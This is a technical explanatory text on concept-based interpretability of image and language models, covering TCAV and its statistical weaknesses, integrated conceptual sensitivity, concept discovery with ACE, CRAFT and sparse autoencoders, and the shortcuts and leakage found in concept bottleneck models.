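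The researchers also tried TCAV on adversarial images, which are altered to make a network give a chosen wrong answer. One was essentially random noise, yet the network labelled it "zebra" with 100% confidence. Its TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra photographs. The researchers suggested that unusual scores might help to flag such attacks, but did not claim a working defence.

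### A significant score for a colour the network ignored

Schrouff and colleagues tested TCAV on the small network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical, because they could check its behaviour directly. The bars were red or green at random. They changed the colour of each test bar and measured how much the predicted probability changed. The average change was 0.0011 out of a possible 1, so colour had almost no effect on the network's predictions.

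TCAV nevertheless gave colour a significant score in two of the network's three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score does not reflect their size. Colour seemed to push the prediction in one direction in the first two layers and in the opposite direction in the third.

The CAVs worked well as classifiers, separating the two colours perfectly at every layer, but TCAV wrongly indicated that the network used colour when it only encoded it. When the researchers trained a second network to recognise colour instead, orientation was hard to read from its activations, and almost impossible by the third layer. A network may therefore retain only some of the concepts that are irrelevant to its task.

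The problem appears in the last layer of a network with two classes, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · a + b. The gradient of this score is w for every input, so the sensitivity w · v is also the same for every input. Either all the sensitivities are positive and the TCAV score is 1, or none are and the score is 0. The score can't be 0.5, even for a concept that hardly matters.

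If the CAV for colour is almost at right angles to w, a slight tilt towards or away from w determines whether the score is 1 or 0. If the CAV happens to tilt towards w in most training runs, the scores are nearly always 1, while random CAVs give a mixture of 0s and 1s. The significance test will then show a real difference, but it won't show that the effect behind the difference is tiny.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) had reported this earlier, using similar bars. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour on the network's output was 0.00, but the TCAV score was 0.76, which would normally suggest that colour matters. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect rose to 0.58 and the TCAV score to 1.00. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a neutral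 TCAV score is 0.5.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

The repair that Schrouff and colleagues proposed takes account of how much the prediction changes. They borrowed from integrated gradients, a heat-map method that compares a photograph with an uninformative baseline, such as a black image. It adds up each pixel's effect along a straight path from the baseline to the photograph. Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) does something similar with activations and a CAV:

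ICS(x) = [(a − a₀) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇gₖ(a₀ + u(a − a₀)) · v du

Here a stands for the photograph's activations and a₀ for the baseline's, and u runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The first factor measures how far the photograph lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept. The second is the average sensitivity along the path. Their product estimates how much of the change in predicted probability comes from the concept. The score for a whole class is the average ICS over its photographs.

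Averaging along a path also helps with a weakness of ordinary derivatives. If stripes have already raised the probability of "zebra" to 0.99, more stripes can hardly raise it further, so the sensitivity at that point is close to zero. The average also includes earlier points on the path, where stripes made a difference.

For the last layer of a network with two classes, the formula becomes much simpler. If the baseline is the nearest point at which the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5, then

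ICS(x) = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights w. Suppose the network gives a vertical bar a probability of 0.98 of being vertical. If the cosine for orientation is 0.99, its ICS is about 0.47. If the cosine for colour is 0.05, its ICS is 0.0012. If retraining tilts the colour CAV the other way, the cosine becomes −0.05 and the TCAV score jumps from 1 to 0, but ICS stays at 0.0012.

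On the real bars, ICS was close to 0 for colour. For orientation, it was around 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal bars, as it should have been.

The researchers then used a harder dataset, in which random objects such as dogs and backpacks appear on random scenes such as bedrooms. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. To test a method, they took a concept's score in the network that should use it and subtracted its highest score for any label in the network that should ignore it. For ICS, a larger difference is better. For TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5.

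At the last layer of a ResNet50, the median difference for "bedroom" was 0.00 with TCAV and 0.90 with ICS. For "dog" it was 1.00 with TCAV and 0.75 with ICS, but the TCAV value ranged from 0 to 1 when the CAV was retrained. TCAV's poor result is partly due to taking the highest score across the ten labels. Because TCAV scores tend to be 0 or 1, an irrelevant concept will often score 1 for at least one label.

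The most obvious weakness of ICS is that its results depend on the choice of baseline. The figures above use the baseline a₀ = a − λv, which removes some of the concept from the photograph's activations. ICS is then the prediction before the removal minus the prediction after it. The result depends on λ, the amount removed. No concept seems to matter if λ is very small, and every concept does if it is very large. With a black image as the baseline, the differences at the same layer fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. With a baseline chosen to make the network as uncertain as possible, they were 0.06 or lower.

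ICS also worked poorly in earlier layers, where there are more activations but no more example pictures. Many different directions can separate the pictures in these layers, so the CAV is less reliable. For "dog", the difference in one earlier layer was about zero. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example pictures improved the results in most layers.

Removing a concept from a network's activations differs from removing it from the photograph. There may be no photograph that produces the altered activations. In some cases, researchers found an image that looked the same as the original and produced activations with the concept reversed, but the network's prediction did not change.

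### Zebras and basketball players

Schrouff and colleagues tested TCAV and ICS on real photographs, using an EfficientNet, an image network trained on ImageNet. At the network's last layer, both methods gave stripes and horses high scores for "zebra". The TCAV scores were 0.176 for dots and 0.0002 for zigzags, which suggests that both patterns count against "zebra", zigzags almost without exception. But the ICS scores for both patterns overlapped with scores from meaningless CAVs, which they made by shuffling the labels of the example pictures.

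That may be the more sensible result, but there was no known answer to check it against. A zigzag pattern could actually lower the "zebra" score slightly. In *Detecting Concepts*, zigzags passed the test at a middle layer of another network, and the chapter treats them as useful for recognising zebras. Both TCAV results could be correct, because each score describes one layer of one network.

Their second example was the class "basketball". They made CAVs for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, and for the perceived gender and race of the players. All four concepts from the game had a TCAV score of 1. Perceived gender scored 0.85 and perceived race 0.91, so TCAV alone would suggest that the network relied on both.

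With ICS, the ball mattered most, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. TCAV had not been able to rank these concepts. The ball's importance made sense, because many of ImageNet's basketball pictures show only a ball. The ICS scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also tried a few hand-picked pictures of players with strong minority attributes, and the network still labelled them "basketball". They warned that this does not prove the model is unbiased.

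That caution is justified. The classifier behind the race CAV was right only 75% of the time, compared with 94% for gender and about 99% for the concepts from the game. A poor CAV can make ICS very small even when the concept matters, as the squared cosine in the simpler formula shows. The gender and race labels were also rough, because the researchers judged gender from appearance and from captions or links such as "Women League", and race from skin tone. Finally, a network could use gender or race in a few unusual pictures without noticeably changing an average over 100.

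The comparison shows that high TCAV scores for gender and race are weak evidence of bias on their own, because colour got significant scores in the orientation network even though it didn't matter at all.

### Why scores change from run to run

Schrouff and colleagues also found that scores for irrelevant concepts could jump between 0 and 1 when they retrained the CAV on a different sample of the same pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that using more random pictures often doesn't solve this.

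The CAV becomes more stable as the number of random pictures, N, increases. Under fairly mild conditions, its variance is proportional to 1/N, and the variance of each sensitivity falls at the same rate. But if a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, the estimates get closer to zero while still falling on both sides of it. The photograph therefore counts as positive in some runs and not in others, however large N is. If a class contains many such photographs, its TCAV score remains unstable.

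Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this with images, text, tables and models that combine images and text. The CAVs became more stable, as expected, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly constant. They recommend splitting the random pictures into several sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of sets.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question that advice. Smaller sets produce noisier CAVs, which pull the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to use all the pictures for one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

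score for one input = Φ(S(x) / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity across retrained CAVs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.5, a photograph with a sensitivity of 2.0 counts as almost exactly 1, and one with a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as 0.66. If retraining changes that 0.2 to −0.2, the photograph's count falls to 0.34. Under the original rule, it would have fallen from 1 to 0.

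Under the assumptions of Schnoor and colleagues, this number is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. It shows how uncertain borderline results are, but it doesn't measure how important the concept is. If more pictures reduced τ from 0.5 to 0.02, the sensitivity of 0.2 would also count as almost 1, although the concept's effect on the prediction would be no larger. A concept like the colour of the bars could get a high score if its tiny effect were consistent, so users also need a measure of the effect's size, such as ICS.

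## How can concepts be found without naming them first?

TCAV and ICS can score the savannah concept only if someone has thought of it and collected pictures of it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out that the possible concepts to test are endless, and that people may fail to pick the right ones. Concept discovery finds concepts first and leaves naming them until afterwards. Its main techniques are clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders.

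### Clustering pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), handles one class at a time. For "zebra" it works like this:

1. Cut 50 zebra photographs into segments, three times over, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph. The pieces then range from whole objects to patches of texture.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the gaps with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
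3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, and keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Discard clusters that have few members or come from only a few photographs.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures.

If dry grass appears in most of the photographs, its segments should have similar activations and form a cluster, even though nobody specified dry grass as a concept. But step 4 can also discard a spurious cue. With the published settings, a cluster found in a quarter of the photographs or fewer is kept only if it has more than 100 segments. The copyright tag described earlier appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, or around ten out of 50, so ACE would probably discard it.

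Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in an Inception-V3 network. For police vans, the lettering on the side mattered, but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and they found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected. Schrouff and colleagues later found the ball most important, but they used a different network and ICS. ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores, which don't measure the size of an effect, so its ranking is weak evidence that jerseys mattered more than the ball.

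The researchers also altered the images, first keeping only segments from the five top-scoring concepts. The network retained about 80% of its original accuracy. When they removed those segments instead, it mislabelled more than 80% of the images it had got right. They then pasted segments from each class's top four concepts at random onto a blank background. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly, so it could identify a zebra from scattered patches of skin without the animal's outline.

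ACE is still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) reports that ACE also works with CAVs that are faster to compute. ACE's main limitation is that each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both striped legs and grass. The grey filling may also affect the activations.

### Splitting activations into parts

CRAFT, the method used to explain the astronaut's "shovel" label, avoids both problems. Fel and colleagues use plain rectangular crops, which need no filling, and allow each crop to contain several concepts in different amounts. They start from all the images the network labels "zebra", including those it labels wrongly, because they want to explain the network rather than the photographs.

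The activations of all the crops form a table A, with one row per crop and one column per activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones:

A ≈ UW, where no entry of U or W is negative

Each row of W is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues transpose W, so its columns are the concepts. The user chooses the number of concepts, and the algorithm searches for the U and W that minimise ½‖A − UW‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the table A and its approximation UW.

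Take an invented layer with three activations and two concepts, where the rows of W are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1):

| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Bare ground with grass | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Legs in tall grass | (2, 6, 3) | 1 | 2 |

The third row is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3). The algorithm computes everything else from the activations alone. A person looking at the crops would probably call concept 1 "stripes" and concept 2 "grass". Sorting the same crops into two clusters would group the legs with the ground and leave the stripes on the legs uncounted.

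This example has only one exact solution, apart from the order and scale of the concepts, because two of the crops each show one concept on its own. If every crop contained both stripes and grass, different blends of the two would fit the numbers equally well. This makes spurious concepts harder to find, because by definition they tend to occur with the real ones. Cropping helps because a crop can show grass without a zebra, but it can't separate stripes from black-and-white colouring.

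Late layers can also merge several ideas into one concept. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of a confusing concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops, one from a different concept, and asking them to find the odd one out. Non-experts succeeded 67% of the time with the narrower concepts and 61% with the original ones. For experts, the rates were 75% and 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

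In one task of the user study mentioned earlier, participants predicted whether a biased model would output "husky" or "wolf". By the last session, those shown CRAFT explanations were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the best heat map, 72.7% for ACE and 62.9% for no explanation. On a task with two kinds of fox, participants scored 49.4% with CRAFT explanations and 58.8% with none. Discovered concepts can therefore be very useful for exposing a simple bias but still fail to explain subtler errors.

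### Measuring the importance of a discovered concept

A pattern can recur in the activations without affecting the prediction, so discovery methods also need a measure of importance. CRAFT uses one from sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in a calculation's inputs affect its result. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of concept i:

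Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in the score when concept i varies and every other concept is held fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the score's total variance. If the "zebra" score were 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers for stripes and grass, stripes would contribute nine times as much variance as grass, and the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1.

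The total index includes interactions between concepts. If the score were M₁ × M₂, so that each concept mattered only when the other was present, both indices would be about 0.57 and would add up to more than 1. The index also has no sign, so stripes would still get 0.9 if they lowered the score. On more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that removing concepts from the activations in order of Sobol index reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

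Ranking concepts doesn't show whether the list is long enough, which was the worry of some participants in Schrouff and colleagues' study. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score to measure this. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the original network. Then

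completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

One study found four concepts in a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Their completeness was 0.97, so the four concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%, assuming that guessing gives 50%.

Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, and a single missing concept can reduce it from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Knowing all but one of them is no better than guessing, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added.

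A high score means that the concepts are sufficient to recover the right labels, not that the network uses them. In the earlier invented example, savannah alone gave the right label for 95% of the photographs and stripes for 93%. Suppose a network follows the stripes rule but its activations also encode savannah perfectly. The small network could learn to turn "savannah" into activations typical of stripes, and the remaining layers would then label 95% of the photographs correctly. Savannah would have a completeness of (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.93 − 0.5), or about 1.05, even though the network ignores it.

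To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For m concepts and completeness η, their ConceptSHAP score is

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The result is the average gain in completeness from adding concept i, over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.8, grass alone 0.6, and the two together 0.9. Stripes add 0.8 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their score is 0.55. Grass adds 0.6 or 0.1, so its score is 0.35.

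The two scores add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Interchangeable concepts also get equal scores, a concept that never adds anything gets 0, and the scores for a sum of two completeness measures are the sums of the separate scores. No other formula has all four properties. But ConceptSHAP divides up completeness, so, like completeness, it doesn't measure what the network uses.

In a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal, one discovered concept matched patches of grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The researchers noted that all three live in grassland. The score shows that grass helps to recover those labels, but someone would have to change the grass in the images to show that the network relies on it. The researchers did change the input for the film reviews, adding phrases typical of each concept to the end. Phrases from the harshest concept, such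 as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons, the units that each compute one number in the activations, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a language model might be active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Examining one neuron at a time would be simpler, but it often wouldn't isolate a single concept.

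The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is the superposition hypothesis. As *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts by giving stripes the direction (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and snow (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron would then be active for both stripes and snow, so it couldn't be named after either one.

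The arrangement works as long as few concepts occur at once. Activations of (2, 0) can only mean stripes, but (1, 1) could mean either stripes and grass together or a larger amount of snow.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations a into a much longer list z, and its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from z:

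z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the active features' strengths, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions replace this penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

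The penalty can also select the wrong features. In the example with two neurons, stripes and grass together rebuild (1, 1) perfectly with a penalty of 2λ, but snow alone does so with a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower for "snow", even if the photograph shows a zebra in a meadow. Layers with thousands of neurons have more room to keep directions apart, but a smaller set of wrong features can still have a lower loss than the correct set.

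CRAFT finds a handful of concepts in the images of one class. Sparse autoencoders produce far larger dictionaries, usually from general text. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 500 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). These autoencoders had 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations, and between about 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

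### Putting names to patterns

People are better at seeing that examples of a discovered concept belong together than at agreeing on what to call it. In a test by Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 people found the odd picture out among ACE's segments 99% of the time. When asked to describe a concept in one word, on average 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word changes the explanation, because a classifier that relies on faces is different from one that relies on people. ACE also returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts, though a person would probably have called them all "ocean".

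Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model to read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description of it. They usually check the description by giving it to a second model, which predicts whether the feature will be active in other passages (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

Some descriptions are still wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that separated places in Italy from other places almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the dictionary for Italy would miss this feature. Worse, someone auditing a classifier that used it might report a reliance on scientists' names and try to fix a problem that didn't exist.

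More examples don't always solve this. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation system choose a masculine word could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". The system is assuming a person's gender from their profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor". Both descriptions fit every example, so a second language model would confirm either one. Only texts about female doctors or men in other jobs can show which is correct.

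### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If the features of a sparse autoencoder correspond to real concepts, they should make concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared two linear probes, which are linear classifiers. The simpler one was trained directly on the activations, like the classifier that produces a CAV. The other was trained on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the yes and no examples.

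For each task, the researchers tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder probe to the options slightly lowered the average result on new data. It didn't help when there were few training examples or when one answer was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, the autoencoder probe did no better than the plain one.

The most relevant test for spurious concepts used eight tasks in which the new data differed from the training data. The researchers translated some texts into another language and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Autoencoder probes often performed worse than plain ones. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French text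 its AUC was 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all, so "mentions of living rooms" was a misleading name for it.

To test whether the probes relied on spurious features, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance and then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the probes had lost on the shifted data. Most of the loss came from relevant features that didn't generalise to that data. Lee and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat transcripts, didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

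Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, looked for the cause using artificial data with known concepts. Some combinations of concepts appeared only in the test, whereas in Waterbirds the unusual combinations do occur in training, but rarely. Autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best features for each input separately made little difference. With the true dictionary, the same procedure reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations. The main fault was therefore in the learned dictionary, whose directions were often wrong.

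In these experiments, an older way of learning dictionaries did better with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% accuracy on new combinations against 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind when there were more concepts. On eight text tasks with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Those tasks did not involve shifted data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that no public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

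Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that make them up. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. A spurious cue that occurs in only a few inputs could easily be among the features an autoencoder misses.

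They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These constrained autoencoders nearly matched normal ones on how well automatic descriptions predicted their features' activity (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence of a correct dictionary. The results don't prove that normal training learns nothing, because the constrained directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees.

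Some of the tests are unreliable. One popular score is meant to measure how well autoencoder features help to remove spurious correlations. To compute it, researchers train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that this score could fall as an autoencoder's training progressed, which would imply that less training is better. With 500 features switched off, the score fell for all four autoencoders in one comparison, and with the standard ten it still fell for two. The most reliable test in the audit used the 113 tasks, on which autoencoders have shown no general advantage.

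These results come mostly from language models with at most nine billion parameters (adjustable weights), so they might not hold for larger models. For now, a linear probe is the better choice for detecting a concept that people can already name and illustrate. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts to examine. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for full stops separated the two groups well. They checked the texts and found that ChatGPT's more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space. They made the same discovery with a linear probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. But the autoencoder's features already had descriptions that anyone could browse, and an autoencoder can separate several cues that a probe combines into one direction.

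## Does building concepts into the model rule out wrong reasons?

The methods described so far explain an already trained network, so they have to estimate how much each concept contributed. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older alternative, the concept bottleneck model, which computes the label only from its own concept predictions.

### From photograph to concepts to label

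A bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor turns an image into a list of concept values, such as 0.9 for stripes and 1.0 for four legs, and the label predictor turns that list into a label. To build one, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the true one. This requires concept labels for every training image, but not for new images.

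They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits the parts separately. The label predictor learns from the true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then trains the label predictor on its outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising a combined loss, label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

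In joint training, a small λ puts more weight on accurate labels than on accurate concepts. At λ = 0, nothing in the loss trains the units to match their concepts.

Take an invented model with two concepts:

probability of "zebra" = σ(6 × stripes + 2 × four legs − 5)

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score into a probability. With 0.9 for stripes and 1.0 for four legs, the score is 2.4 and the probability is 0.92. Stripes contribute 5.4 to the score and four legs contribute 2, so anyone can read the explanation directly from the model. If a person notices that the animal is a plain brown horse, they can set stripes to 0, and the probability falls to 0.05. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention, and it changes the value inside the model but not the photograph.

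The main argument for bottlenecks is that the label predictor in a strict bottleneck model receives only the concept values, so its step from concepts to label needs no after-the-fact explanation. TCAV, by contrast, can give a significant score to a concept that a network encodes but does not use, like the colour of the bars.

### The original results

Koh and colleagues tried the design on 36,369 examples from a collection of knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for the joint and sequential models and 0.441 for a standard network. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model mislabelled 19.9% of the bird test images and the other two bottleneck models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for the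 standard network. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it raised the error rate on the bird photographs by between two and seven percentage points.

The concept units for birds were wrong about 3% of the time, while linear classifiers trained to predict the same attributes from the standard network's activations had an error of 9%. If people already know which concepts matter, building them into the model gives more accurate concept values than extracting them from a trained network afterwards.

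To simulate an expert's corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others when they corrected no concepts, but best when they corrected all ten, because its label predictor had learned from true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, because its units didn't match the concepts well enough.

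Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects against misleading backgrounds. In training, each bird species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test, the backgrounds were shuffled. The joint bottleneck mislabelled 48.2% of the birds, which is still nearly half but much better than the standard network's 62.7%. They explain that several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears with several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any of them. They warn that another set of concepts might not help at all.

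### A wrong reason one step earlier

Predicting a concept is also a classification task, so the concept predictor can learn shortcuts like any other network. In the earlier example of 1,000 zebras and 1,000 horses, suppose someone labels every zebra "striped" and every horse "not striped". The presence or absence of savannah then predicts the "stripes" label correctly for 95% of the photographs, just as it predicted the animal, so the unit named "stripes" may learn to respond to dry grass.

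When the invented model receives a photograph of a zebra on the savannah, its "stripes" unit outputs 0.9 because of the grass, and the probability of "zebra" is 0.92. The label and the concept value are both right, because the zebra does have stripes. But the explanation that stripes in the image led to the label is false, and nothing in the output reveals this. For the same zebra in a stable, the unit might output 0.2, and the probability would fall to 0.14. A person could correct the concept value and get the right label, but the unit would make the same mistake on the next such photograph.

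High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network recognises concepts from the right evidence, because the test photographs may have the same skew as the training photographs, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Their bird labels may even encourage the network to use the wrong evidence. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the attributes that most of its members had. A crow could then be labelled as having a black tail in a photograph where its tail is hidden, which rewards a network for inferring the tail colour from something else.

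Bottlenecks for text have the same weakness. CB-LLM, which Chung-En Sun and colleagues published in 2025, adds a layer of named concepts to a language model. In an occupation classifier built this way, the word "he" could raise the value of a unit for "performs surgery", just as it could raise the score for "surgeon" in the earlier example. The explanation would then list "performs surgery" but not gender, even though gender affected the result. A counterfactual pair differing only in the pronoun would reveal this if the unit's value changed.

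### Covering the wrong part of the picture

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept units respond to parts of an image that should be irrelevant to them. They used three tests:

- In the first, an algorithm searches for the change outside a concept's region that shifts the concept's predicted value the most.
- In the second, the researchers compare real images that agree on the concept but differ in other ways, and record the largest difference in its predicted value.
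- In the third, they black out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and compare the two shifts.

The first test used artificial images with a triangle or a square in each position. The shapes were independent, so the shape on the left gave no information about the one on the right. All the models learned to predict every concept and label correctly, but changes outside a concept's region could still shift the concept's predicted value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the models with seven layers. The altered images can look unlike anything in the training data, so this is a worst case, but the result shows that shortcuts in the data aren't the only cause of the problem.

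Covering parts of ordinary photographs is more realistic. The table shows the average shift in a concept's value for a standard bottleneck and for a probabilistic one, which represents each concept as a range of likely values.

| Images | Model | Concept's own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | Probabilistic | 0.384 | 0.329 |
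| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. With the tail covered, for instance, a model could still predict the tail's colour, apparently by inferring it from the head or body. Filling the covered area with average colours instead of black gave similar results. Inferring a tail's colour from the rest of the bird is often reasonable, but the concept value then gives little indication of whether the tail itself contributed to the label.

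Raman and colleagues recommend the probabilistic model and another newer design, which represents each concept by several numbers. On the artificial images, these reduced the worst-case shift from 1.00 to 0.64 and 0.72. However, judging by the table, the probabilistic model often seems less sensitive to everything, including the part it should respond to. For artificial shapes, it is much worse than the standard model at telling relevant parts from irrelevant ones. Neither penalising large weights nor including adversarial images in training brought the worst-case shift below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

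More varied training data was more promising. In the second test, models trained on more combinations of concepts gave more consistent values for images that shared a concept. This fits the zebra example, where adding photographs of tigers in forests and striped deckchairs on beaches would make savannah a much poorer guide to stripes.

### Extra information in the concept values

A concept value can also carry information unrelated to its concept. Suppose a joint model has to tell zebras from tigers, but "stripes" is its only concept. Both animals are striped, so the concept should not help. The network could still output 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers. Both values round to "striped", so the concept accuracy is perfect. The label predictor can then separate the animals by checking whether the value is above 0.85.

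Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the yes-or-no concept value and ĉ is the graded prediction. H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the values after the bar are known. If zebras and tigers are equally common, knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the unit outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, knowing the output leaves none, so one bit has leaked.

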